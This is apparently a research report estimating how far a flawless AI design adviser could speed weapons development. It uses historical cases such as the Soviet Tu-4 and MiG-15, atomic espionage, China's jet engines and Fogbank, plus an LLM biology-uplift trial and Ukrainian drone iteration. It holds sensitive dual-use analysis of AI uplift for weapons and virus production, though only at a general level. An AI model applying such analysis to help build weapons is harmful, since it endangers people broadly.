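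Army leaders responded by ordering production to start 18 months earlier than planned and the first physical prototype to be delivered at least three months earlier. Officials told GAO that the earlier prototype date had made it harder to remove weight before the prototype was built. The aircraft should first fly in early 2028. GAO does not blame the digital tools for any of this, and they may still save time. So far, though, they have not prevented this aircraft from gaining weight during development, as new aircraft commonly do.

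A digital twin also cannot serve its main purpose until the real machine exists, because it depends on measurements from that machine. It can help with testing, production and maintenance, but engineers have to rely on ordinary models in early design.

An oracle could ease some of the problems that programmes say keep them from using these tools, but not others. Digital twins need upfront funding and staff with scarce skills, and 40 of the 48 programmes had trouble hiring or keeping acquisition staff. An oracle could do much of the specialists' work. Programmes also said that companies own the data and that classified networks are not connected to other systems. The same obstacles would arise when a government tried to give an oracle the data it needed, and the government would have to renegotiate contracts and change security rules to remove them.

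### AI and software releases

Software is a good test of how AI affects finished products, because developers need no factory or raw materials. In a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise in proportion.

If coding became 2.8 times faster, finished releases became 1.3 times more frequent, and nothing else changed, the speed-up formula implies that coding accounts for roughly 36% of the work that limits releases. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only about 56%. This estimate assumes that the highest figure for activity applies to every project and that releases did not become larger or better, so the true share could be quite different.

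The remaining work on software includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and fitting it into existing products. AI could do some of that too, and a company that trusted the code completely could skip much of the reviewing. The pace of releases might then catch up with the pace of coding. More products would not automatically attract more users, though, as the downloads show.

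Measurements of this kind are rarer for hardware. The useful figure for an engine or a material is the time from the start of design until a part passes its tests, and the time an AI takes to produce a design is a poor substitute for it. Moderna, for example, designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, but testing it took much longer.

### The last few errors

All these tools left errors behind, so they may be a poor guide to what a flawless adviser could do. When a single serious error is enough to force another rework cycle, removing most errors can save little time.

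Suppose a new chip design has 20 serious faults, and the company must remake the chip if its design tools miss any of them. If the tools catch each fault independently with the same probability, the chance that the first version works is that probability raised to the 20th power.

| Chance of catching each fault | Chance that the first chip works |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
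| 99% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% |

A tool that improved from 80% to 90% would halve the number of faults, but the company would still have to remake the chip in seven cases out of eight. Improving from 95% to 100% would remove far fewer faults but shorten the schedule much more. Faults cause less delay in real projects, because engineers can often work around a fault or fix several in one cycle. Still, this pattern could explain why decades of better tools have saved so little time, and it suggests that a flawless adviser would save more than the record of those tools implies.

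The earlier tools were also narrow. CFD predicted how air would flow over the 787's wing, but it could not predict that suppliers would fall behind or that the fasteners would run out. An oracle could have examined the suppliers' plans and identified the fasteners as a risk early enough for Boeing to order more. Such advice might have saved more time than a better wing. It would have depended on honest reports from the suppliers and on managers willing to act on it before anything had gone wrong.

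Organisations have also chosen to use much of the benefit of better design tools for things other than speed. Boeing used it to make the 777 cheaper and more reliable, and chip companies used it to build more complicated chips. An oracle's owner in an arms race could instead ask for the simplest weapon that would do the job, much as the US Navy accepted a shorter range in the first Polaris missile.

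## Countries that already had a working design

A country that obtains a rival's working weapon starts with a design it knows can succeed. Its experience is the closest historical match to receiving a flawless design, because better design tools have always left some errors behind. Soviet engineers copied an American bomber, a British jet engine and the American atomic bomb in the 1940s. Libya later bought plans and equipment for a nuclear weapon but never built one.

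### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War, with pressurised cabins and remote-controlled guns. Its development cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft. The United States had refused Stalin's requests for heavy bombers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, his air force had only about 32 usable four-engine bombers.

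On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to produce an exact copy of the B-29 within two years. The copy was later named the Tu-4. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept another for reference and continued to fly the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draughtsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings. Tupolev had to coordinate 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. Managers who missed a deadline had to explain themselves to Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police.

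The engineers also had to find out what each part was made of. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants as especially hard to reproduce. Even ordinary aluminium sheet was a problem, because the B-29's skin was normally a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick and Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that thickness. For each part, engineers had to work out whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would be strong enough without being too heavy. The Tu-4's skin ended up between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick, yet the aircraft weighed only about 1% more than the original.

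Instead of copying the B-29's engine, Tupolev used a Soviet one descended from American designs that the Soviet Union had built under licence. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this engine kept the B-29's turbocompressor and heat-resistant bearings. Soviet factories could not make tyres large enough for the bomber, so agents bought them on the war-surplus market in the West. Soviet engineers reproduced the remote-control system for the guns, which Western observers had thought they could not do.

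Nuclear Companion's *Tupolev Tu-4 Production* reports that the main factory, at Kazan, received its manufacturing drawings in April 1946 and completed the first aircraft in February 1947. Smithsonian magazine dates real operational service to 1948 and 1949. Counting to mid-1949, the programme lasted about four years.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the B-29 apart and drawing the copy | June 1945 to April 1946 | 10 |
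| Equipping the factory and building the first aircraft | April 1946 to February 1947 | 10 |
| Preparing for the first flight | February to May 1947 | 3 |
| Flight tests, corrections and early production | May 1947 to mid-1949 | 25 |

If an adviser had supplied finished drawings on the day of Stalin's order, the programme would have saved at most the first 10 of these 48 months, a speed-up of about a quarter. The factory would still have needed new tooling, and thousands of workers who were already working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, would still have had to learn new skills. Production also grew slowly, from 17 aircraft in 1948 to 161 in 1949 and 312 in 1950, according to Soviet archive figures quoted by Nuclear Companion.

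Better advice might also have shortened the last stage. Early Tu-4s suffered from overheating engines, runaway propellers and faulty landing gear. The B-29's engines had also overheated when it entered service, so the Soviet Union had copied a design that worked but had significant flaws. Some of the other faults came from Soviet parts or manufacturing. No published account divides the 25 months between flaws in the original design and faults in Soviet production.

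Copying the B-29 took about as long as developing it. The US Army ordered the first prototypes in 1940, and the bomber entered combat in June 1944. But American industry was much stronger, and the Army put the B-29 into production before engineers had finished testing it. A fairer comparison is with the bomber Tupolev was designing when Stalin cancelled it. That aircraft was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. The copy very probably entered service sooner than Tupolev's own design would have, though nobody can say by how many years.

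### A jet engine without the drawings

In 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy two types of British jet engine, the Rolls-Royce Nene and the smaller Derwent, along with the right to manufacture them. Hansard (1948), the official record of the British Parliament, shows that Rolls-Royce received permission to sell ten Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947. The company also sold 30 Derwents. The government refused to sell the manufacturing rights, so the engines came without drawings or process instructions, but Soviet engineers could run them and take them apart. The article *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* claims that Soviet intelligence also obtained documentation for both engines.

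Soviet designers already had an airframe that needed a powerful engine. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet That Shocked the West*, they put the British engines straight into prototypes of the MiG-15 fighter while they copied the Nene. This Day in Aviation dates the first prototype's flight to 30 December 1947, 15 months after the first export permission. By October 1949, about three years after that permission, fighter squadrons had the MiG-15 and Soviet factories were making an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity.

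The sale caused a political row in Britain after MiG-15s fought British and allied forces in Korea. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1953), the Labour politician George Wigg said engineers had told him that the real secret was manufacturing know-how, which a buyer could not get even by owning the engine. Toby Low, a junior minister in the Conservative government, answered that the Soviet Union had copied the Nene. He estimated that Britain's lead in this type of engine had shrunk from five years in 1946 to three or less in 1949. His superior, Duncan Sandys, had told Parliament that the sale reduced the lead by about two years (Hansard (1953)).

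Both ministers were attacking the previous Labour government, so they had a reason to exaggerate the damage. Even so, the Soviet copies show that Wigg overstated his case, because skilled engineers with their own jet programme could work out much of the missing know-how from working examples. Wigg was right that this took time. Soviet engineers drew the Derwent and identified its materials fairly quickly, but then had more difficulty finding a substitute for its heat-resistant nickel alloy.

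The Nene probably reached service faster than the Tu-4 because it was a single component for an aircraft that Soviet designers were developing anyway. The purchased engines also let them test that aircraft before they could make the engine themselves. With only perfect drawings, they would have had to build an engine before the prototype could fly.

### Spies and the Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet spies began reporting on Western atomic research in 1941, and by October 1945 they had supplied very detailed information on the American plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate put the spies' material at 10,000 typewritten pages. The Soviet Union carried out its first test on 29 August 1949, almost four years after it received the detailed design. The United States took 31.5 months to go from ordering its plutonium plant to its first test, and it had started without a finished design.

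The Soviet Union was slower mainly because it lacked materials and industry. Ord reports that in 1943 its programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, whereas the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. It also had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, a small fraction of what a graphite reactor needed. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Soviet troops then found uranium in Germany, and the head of the Soviet programme said this allowed the first plutonium reactor to start about a year earlier.

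Historians often estimate that all the espionage saved one to two years. The captured uranium may therefore have saved half as much time as thousands of pages of secrets, or just as much. The two savings could overlap, since a reactor needs both uranium and people who know how to build one.

The historian Richard Rhodes estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme two years. Ord attributes this mainly to spies telling the programme about plutonium in March 1943. Otherwise it would have learned of the plutonium route only in August 1945, when the American government published an official report on its bomb project. On this estimate, most of the benefit came from learning which route to take. The detailed design was worth less because the programme could not use it until it had plutonium. An oracle could have given the same advice about the route in 1941, but it could not have supplied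 the uranium ore.

Soviet leaders also had to decide whether to believe what their spies sent them. Some of that intelligence was unreliable, and the American report was useful largely because it confirmed what the spies had sent. Stalin's government expanded the programme immediately after the bombing of Hiroshima, which proved that the weapon worked. An oracle's owner would have no such proof that a new kind of weapon would work.

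The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but its air force did not yet have a weapon it could use. A Tu-4 first dropped an atomic bomb in a test on 18 October 1951, six years after the detailed design arrived. Britain also knew a great deal about the bomb, because British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but it did not test one until 1952.

### Libya's purchases

Libya had far less relevant industry than the Soviet Union. From the 1990s it secretly bought centrifuges and parts for enriching uranium from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. The network later sold it weapon design documents. Important parts of the equipment never arrived, and Libya could not easily make them itself. In December 2003, under American and British pressure, Libya agreed to give up the programme. It had not enriched a useful amount of uranium or built a weapon.

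The Libyan case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Libya had held the design documents for only about two years when it gave up, while the Soviet Union needed almost four years with a much larger effort. A more determined Libyan government might eventually have succeeded. But the programme had no enriched uranium to use in a weapon, so the documents were clearly not what was holding it back. Better documents would not have solved the uranium problem unless they had also helped Libya make or obtain the missing equipment.

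### How industry affected the delay

The dates below start with Stalin's order for the Tu-4, the first export permission for the Nene, and the arrival of the detailed design for the bomb.

| Case | Design received | Industrial base | Years to first article | Years to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nene and MiG-15 | Working engines, no manufacturing rights | Existing jet industry and a suitable airframe | 1.3, with a British-built engine | 3.1 |
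| Tu-4 | Three working aircraft and some manuals | Large aircraft industry, weak in electronics and some materials | 1.7 | About 4 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Detailed description | Good physicists, little uranium, no plutonium industry | 3.9 | 6 to the first air drop |
| Libyan nuclear weapon | Documents and incomplete equipment | Very little relevant industry | Never | Never |

The delay was shorter where the recipient's industry was closer to that of the country that created the design, as we would expect if manufacturing determines how long development takes once a design is available. Four cases cannot prove this, especially since three come from one dictatorship in one decade. The Soviet government could force hundreds of factories to cooperate and punish people who failed, so another country with the same industry might have taken longer. The weapons also differed in difficulty, and a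 nuclear weapon would probably have taken longer than a jet engine in any country.

*Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011), a study of Chinese military aviation, distinguishes industrial capacity from knowledge. It defines industrial capacity as the ability to make every component and assemble the product with a country's own labour. Knowledge includes how to design and manufacture the components and make them work together. An oracle could supply much of the knowledge but not the capacity. China still lacked that capacity when it copied foreign fighters but continued to import their engines.

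A country can avoid the manufacturing problem by buying finished weapons, but fielding them can still take years. Saunders and Wiseman estimate that a developing country buying an advanced fighter may need four to five years from signing the deal to get its first unit to initial operational capability. The seller has usually finished the design and has a working production line, so the buyer is waiting for deliveries, pilots and maintenance. Stalin's engineers got copied aircraft into service in three to four years because they worked under a crash programme, which makes the two kinds of schedule hard to compare directly. Still, a ready design clearly does not cut peacetime fielding to months.

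### Where an oracle would help more than a captured weapon

Boeing had designed the B-29 for American factories, so much of the Soviet effort went into adapting the design to Soviet ones. An oracle could avoid this work by designing for the sheet metal, alloys and machine tools its owner already had. Stalin insisted on an exact copy because changing one part could force changes to many others. An oracle could calculate all those changes at once. It could also explain how to make a part, which engineers otherwise have to infer from the finished part.

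An oracle could also recommend a different weapon that its owner's workers could build more easily. During the war, Soviet factories with largely unskilled workers produced about 33,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft, a sturdy design with few instruments. The same industry had trouble maintaining quality when it mass-produced more complex aircraft. If an oracle could design a long-range bomber almost as simple as the Il-2, its owner might field it much faster than the Soviet Union fielded the Tu-4. But such a design may not exist, because a bomber needs powerful engines and a light structure to fly far with a heavy load, and those are hard to make in any factory.

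In other respects the copyists had an easier task than an oracle's owner. Stalin knew that the B-29 worked, so he could commit 900 factories and institutes to copying it before any copy had flown. His engineers could compare each new part with a real one, and his test crews could train on an American bomber. The engineers also used parts from the dismantled B-29 to build a passenger version, which flew six months before the first Tu-4. An oracle's owner would have to build the first example from documents alone.

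The Soviet Union still had to test the Tu-4, even though it was copied from a proven bomber, Boeing's B-29. Twenty aircraft went through acceptance trials, and flight tests continued through 1949. The trials were necessary because the B-29's success did not show whether Soviet factories had built their copies properly.

A rough calculation shows how these differences might offset each other. Suppose an oracle had eliminated the 10 months of drawing and half of the 25 months of testing and early production. The Tu-4 would then have taken about 25 months instead of 48, nearly doubling the speed. But nobody would have flown the oracle's design before, so the owner might have wanted to fly a prototype before equipping its factories. If that had taken a year, the total would have been about 37 months, and the speed-up only about 1.3 times. An owner that trusted the oracle enough to skip the prototype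 would have kept the larger gain, but risked equipping its factories for a bomber that did not work.

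## Materials, process knowledge and tooling: China's jet engines

Soviet engineers took about three years to copy the Nene and put it into service, although they had trouble replacing the heat-resistant alloy in its sister engine. Modern fighter engines run much hotter, and China needed decades to make a good one. For much of that time it had foreign engines to take apart, including one for which it also had a licence and the drawings. China's history therefore gives some idea of how long engineers can know what a part should look like before they can make it reliably.

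### What a turbine blade has to survive

In a jet engine, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. Hotter gas generally lets an engine of the same size produce more thrust. According to Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*, gas enters the turbine of China's newest fighter engine at about 1,580°C (1,850 kelvin). The nickel alloys in turbine blades start to melt at roughly 1,300°C.

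A blade survives because cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow passages inside it and out through small holes, forming a protective film over the surface. A thin ceramic coating keeps out more of the heat. The blade must also withstand the force of rotation. A 100-gram blade 30 centimetres from the centre of a shaft turning 14,000 times a minute pulls outwards as hard as a hanging weight of about 6.6 tonnes. Hot metal under such a load slowly stretches, which engineers call creep, until the blade rubs against the casing or breaks.

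Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperatures it tends to fail along the boundaries between them. Foundries therefore cast the most heavily loaded blades as single crystals. They pour molten alloy into a ceramic mould and cool it slowly from one end, so one crystal grows through the whole blade. A ceramic core inside the mould forms the cooling passages, and workers dissolve the core afterwards.

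A drawing can specify the alloy, the direction of the crystal and the thickness of every wall, but the foundry still has to produce them. If the mould cools unevenly, a second crystal may start to grow. If the core shifts by a fraction of a millimetre, one wall is too thin and overheats in service. Slight surface contamination can make the coating flake off after many cycles of heating and cooling.

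### Yield and service life

Yield is the share of parts that pass inspection. Suppose an engine needs 60 single-crystal blades and a foundry casts 1,500 a month.

| Yield | Good blades a month | Engines a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 5 |
| 50% | 750 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 20 |

With a yield of 20%, the foundry could reach 20 engines a month by quadrupling its equipment, but it would have to wait for new furnaces and train people to run them. Raising the yield is cheaper but takes repeated experiments. The staff change a setting, cast a batch, cut up some of the blades to look for defects, and try again. An oracle could reduce the number of experiments by telling them which setting to change. It would first need measurements from the foundry's own furnace, because two furnaces of the same model can have hot spots in different places.

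Service life takes longer to establish. If an engine is supposed to run for 2,000 hours between overhauls, testing it for that long takes at least 83 days, even running day and night. If a coating fails near the end, the engineers have to change the process and start again. Four such rounds take 11 months, even if an oracle diagnoses each failure instantly. Running ten engines at once shows how much they vary, but each still needs the full 83 days.

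Engineers can speed up ageing by running an engine hotter or harder than normal. They then need measurements to reliably convert hours of harsh testing into hours of ordinary use. An air force in a hurry could also put engines into service early and inspect them often. Flawless process instructions would prevent the failed rounds, but the owner would still learn only gradually whether its factory had followed them well enough.

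### From the Spey to the WS-15

China's aircraft industry began in the 1950s by building Soviet aircraft with Soviet help. According to Saunders and Wiseman, China lost access to the latest technology after the two governments fell out around 1960. It then made modest improvements to 1950s designs and took equipment apart to fill gaps in its documents.

In 1975 China bought a licence from Rolls-Royce to manufacture the Spey, a jet engine from the 1960s, and received both drawings and technical help. Chinese workers had assembled a few engines for testing by about 1980, but China did not make the engine entirely from its own parts until the early 2000s. Technical difficulty explains only part of that delay, because for years the programme had little money and no aircraft in production that needed the engine. The JH-7 fighter-bomber, which eventually used it, first flew in 1988.

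From the early 1990s Russia sold China modern Su-27 fighters and their AL-31 engines, and it later agreed to let China assemble 200 more of the fighters from kits. In *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, James Lewis (2014) told a US congressional commission that China revealed its own near-identical fighter, the J-11, about halfway through the assembly. The engine took longer to replace, and Saunders and Wiseman found in 2011 that China's two most modern production fighters still used Russian engines.

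China's own engine of this class, the WS-10, drew partly on technical documents for the AL-31 and received design certification in 2005, according to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*. Early WS-10s reportedly needed refurbishment after about 30 hours of running, compared with several hundred for the AL-31. A fighter that flew 150 hours a year would have needed each engine refurbished five times a year instead of once every two or three years. The article cites no source for the 30 hours, but it also reports that the problems led to an industry-wide overhaul of quality control around 2011.

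The J-20, China's stealth fighter, entered service with Russian engines in March 2017. It switched to an improved WS-10 in 2019, 14 years after the original WS-10 was certified. The new engine gave the aircraft adequate thrust, but analysts thought it too weak for supercruise (flying faster than sound for long periods without burning extra fuel in the exhaust). China had designed the J-20 for a more powerful engine, the WS-15. Army Recognition dates the start of its development to the early 1990s, and 19FortyFive to the late 1990s or early 2000s.

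| Date | Progress of the WS-15 |
|---|---|
| 1990s | Development probably begins |
| 2005 | Engineers test the core of the engine |
| Mid-2010s | Prototypes reportedly fail at high thrust |
| Early 2022 | A J-20 carries the engine in a flight test |
| 2023 | An official says mass production has begun, and a J-20 apparently flies with two WS-15s |
| January 2026 | The manufacturer publishes a picture of a J-20A with WS-15s in production primer |

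The official quoted in 2023 worked for the materials institute of AECC, the state engine company. He claimed that the institute had "tackled all bottlenecks" in making the engine, according to Kadidal and Narayanan's *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*. Chen's *China May Have Flown J-20 With Domestic WS-15 Engines* reports a less confident statement by the institute's programme lead. He said that both engines were in serial production, but acknowledged weaknesses in the supply of wrought superalloys, heat-resistant metals shaped by forging or rolling. He called for more investment to meet the country's production plans.

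The 2026 picture shows an aircraft in yellow primer, which new aircraft usually have during production and acceptance flights. 19FortyFive describes production of the engine as limited and expects wider use during 2026 and 2027. It also cites estimates from satellite images that China builds 100 to 120 J-20s a year. Equipping all of them with WS-15s would take 200 to 240 engines a year, not counting spares. China has not published how many WS-15s it makes.

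Outside estimates put the WS-15's maximum thrust at about 160 to 180 kilonewtons, against more than 156 for the F119 in the American F-22. Thrust is a poor guide to how long an engine lasts. The F119 has a two-decade service record, while nobody outside China knows how often a WS-15 needs an overhaul or how much one engine differs from the next. 19FortyFive reports that the WS-15's single-crystal blades are particularly hard to mass-produce consistently.

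China has also developed the WS-20, a larger engine for its Y-20 transport aircraft. In *Chinese WS20 engine likely entering operational service*, Kadidal and Narayanan describe pictures of a Y-20 that has four WS-20s and is painted in service colours instead of the primer on earlier test aircraft. The WS-20 would replace a Russian engine and should let the Y-20 carry more and fly farther. Its reliability is just as hard to judge from outside.

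### What ended the delay

Difficulties with materials and manufacturing delayed China for a long time, but it eventually succeeded. The need to catch up does not explain all of the 25 years or more that it spent on the WS-15. American engineers began work on the F119 in the early 1980s, and the F-22, which it powers, entered service in 2005. Even the leading country took more than 20 years, partly because the aircraft programme moved slowly.

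Lewis attributes China's progress in weapons generally to sustained spending, foreign technology and better manufacturing. Western companies that opened joint aircraft factories in China taught local workers to machine parts accurately, weld well and assemble aircraft carefully. Workers could then apply those skills to military aircraft. Chinese spies also stole data from foreign weapon programmes, including test results, design changes and accounts of how engineers had overcome production problems.

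An oracle could plausibly have supplied much of what the spies stole, and decades earlier. But Lewis argues that the data became more valuable as China trained people who could understand and use it. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli similarly write that stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there".

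The J-20 also suggests that information shortened some work more than other work. Saunders and Wiseman expected the aircraft to enter service in about 2020. It entered service three years sooner, but its intended engine appeared on production aircraft almost nine years later. Lewis thinks China would have needed years longer to produce a stealth fighter without espionage, and he noted in 2014 that China was still struggling with jet engines. Spies may have obtained less information about engines, so the gap does not reliably measure how much harder engines were to make.

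Nobody has published how much of the WS-15's schedule was spent on failed designs and how much on building up an industry. About 21 years passed between the core tests in 2005 and the picture in 2026, and prototypes were still failing roughly ten years in. If flawless advice had made those first ten years unnecessary, the work would have taken 11 years, a speed-up of about 1.9 times. If the industry had still needed seven of those ten years to develop alloy suppliers, install furnaces and train staff, the work would have taken 18 years, a speed-up of less than 1.2 times.

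### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some of what China lacked was tacit knowledge. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that such knowledge was crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They defined it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. An oracle could write down what experts had merely failed to record, but a person may have to practise a skill that words cannot fully convey.

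In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to do engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi reason that if weapons design stopped and the designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent some of what it had once known.

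The United States later had this experience with Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in some of its warheads. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and then dismantled the main plant. In 2000 the NNSA decided to make it again to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

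The NNSA recognised the risk and planned to build a new plant early, practise in a surviving pilot plant and develop a substitute material. The new plant was supposed to open in March 2005, leaving two years to perfect the process, but it opened about a year late. The site had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years. The contractor underestimated the time needed to train staff and calibrate instruments, and disagreed with the NNSA about safety rules.

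In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains the fault, drawing on a 2009 article from Los Alamos. Workers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new Fogbank lacked an impurity in the original that turned out to be essential, so they had to change the process to keep it.

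The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make FOGBANK. It said that any new process for such a complex material brings difficulties, though it admitted that the loss of experienced staff had made them worse (statement reproduced in Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). The agency had an obvious interest in playing down the episode, but the two accounts are compatible, because its staff could have had the old instructions without knowing that the impurity mattered.

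Given measurements of both the old and the new material, an oracle could probably have found the cause sooner. With correct instructions from the start, the NNSA might have finished the first warhead in 2007 as planned, seven years after the programme began instead of eight. Opening the plant on time might have had the same effect, since GAO found that the plant's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly. At best, flawless instructions would also have made the two years of practice unnecessary, and the plant could have produced usable Fogbank when it opened in 2006, about two years earlier than it did.

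Better design might have helped more by avoiding Fogbank. In 2000 the NNSA considered a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make, but the simulations of the time could not show that it would work identically to Fogbank. The Navy also preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests. By 2007 simulations had improved enough for the NNSA to reconsider the substitute. An oracle that could have made a convincing case for the substitute in 2000 might have spared the NNSA from rebuilding the old process, if the Navy had accepted its calculations.

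### What an adviser could put into words

Problems that engineers attribute to tacit knowledge can have quite different remedies.

| What the workers lack | What advice could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that nobody recorded, such as the role of an impurity | Suggest which differences to look for | Measuring samples |
| Judgement by eye, such as whether cells look healthy | Judge from a camera image | Fitting a good enough camera |
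| A hand skill, such as welding thin sheet | Explain the movement and correct each attempt | Practice |
| Familiarity with one furnace | Choose where to put sensors and what settings to try | Trial runs on that furnace |

Advice helps most with tasks that workers judge by eye, because an oracle with a camera could make the judgement for them. It helps less with manual skills, because good coaching shortens practice but does not eliminate it. Even if the oracle coached a thousand welders at once, each would still need time to practise. A factory could avoid some of that delay by buying welding robots, but it would then have to wait for the robots and get them working.

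An oracle could also design for less skilled workers. A jet-engine equivalent of the Soviet Il-2 might run its turbine cooler and give less thrust. The J-20's interim engine had a similar effect, giving China a usable fighter years earlier but not the performance it wanted. An owner that needed the world's best engine would have less room to simplify and would depend more on the skill of its foundries.

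### A trial of AI advice in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI advice helps inexperienced people do hands-on work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. A randomly chosen half could use leading AI chatbots and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

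The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% | 62.5% |

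The small difference in the core sequence could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit either. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI gave modest help. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. After the trial, the researchers combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

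Part of the problem was that the chatbots often recommended the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task. People with AI requested their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. An oracle would not have made those recommendations, so it would probably have helped more than the chatbots did in the trial.

The chatbots were also poor at showing people what to do. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching techniques such as keeping a sample sterile. Participants could send the chatbots photographs, but 40% of those with AI never did. An adviser that watched through a head camera and spoke through an earpiece, as Cotra imagined, might have caught errors that participants did not notice.

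The trial is an imperfect guide to a weapons factory in other ways. A state would give its oracle to experienced technicians, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, and they would have more than eight weeks to learn. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a new factory would have to obtain before anyone could start practising.

AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and users are more familiar with them. A repeat with current models might show a much larger benefit, especially in the DNA task. As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published one.

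## Weapons redesigned in weeks: drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

China spent decades learning to make a modern fighter engine, whereas makers of small drones in the Russia–Ukraine war often build a new version, try it in combat and change it again within weeks. Their work is the strongest evidence that the physical steps of weapons development can be short. But both armies have taken much longer to equip their troops with each new kind of drone than to design it.

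### Why a small drone can change in weeks

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from an onboard camera. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers and with Australian officials and experts. One drone maker put the price of an FPV drone at $500. At that price, crashing ten prototypes costs $5,000, whereas ten failed tests of a $1 million missile would cost $10 million.

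Engineers can also change just one commercial part. A soldier told Molloy that his unit had extended the range of the Mavic, a Chinese camera drone, from 3 kilometres to 15 by fitting new antennas and signal boosters.

Many of the people who make such changes are soldiers. Berthelsen and Hartmann (2026), in *User Innovation in Military Drone Development*, describe how Ukraine's draft put engineers and programmers at the front, where they saw the problems firsthand and could fix some in nearby workshops. Drone companies place staff in the units, join their online discussions and employ people who have flown drones in combat. They then mass-produce the changes that work. The study relies on wartime press coverage and published reports, which probably record more successes than failures.

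Ukraine also changed how it buys weapons. According to *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the army at first could not buy FPV drones through official channels because the military's classification system had no name for them. In 2023 the government created a separate budget and simpler rules for drones. Companies now pay for their own prototypes, and almost 700 frontline units can buy directly from them. UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that the defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day. A ministry that kept its peacetime purchasing rules would gain little from superhuman design advice, even if it could get a new drone design in an afternoon.

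### How long one cycle takes

Published estimates of a full cycle range from two weeks to three months. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, recorded that it took two months to go from a need at the front to a mass-produced FPV drone, according to CSIS. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, put the cycle of new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank. Molloy reports that major changes to long-range drones take four to six weeks.

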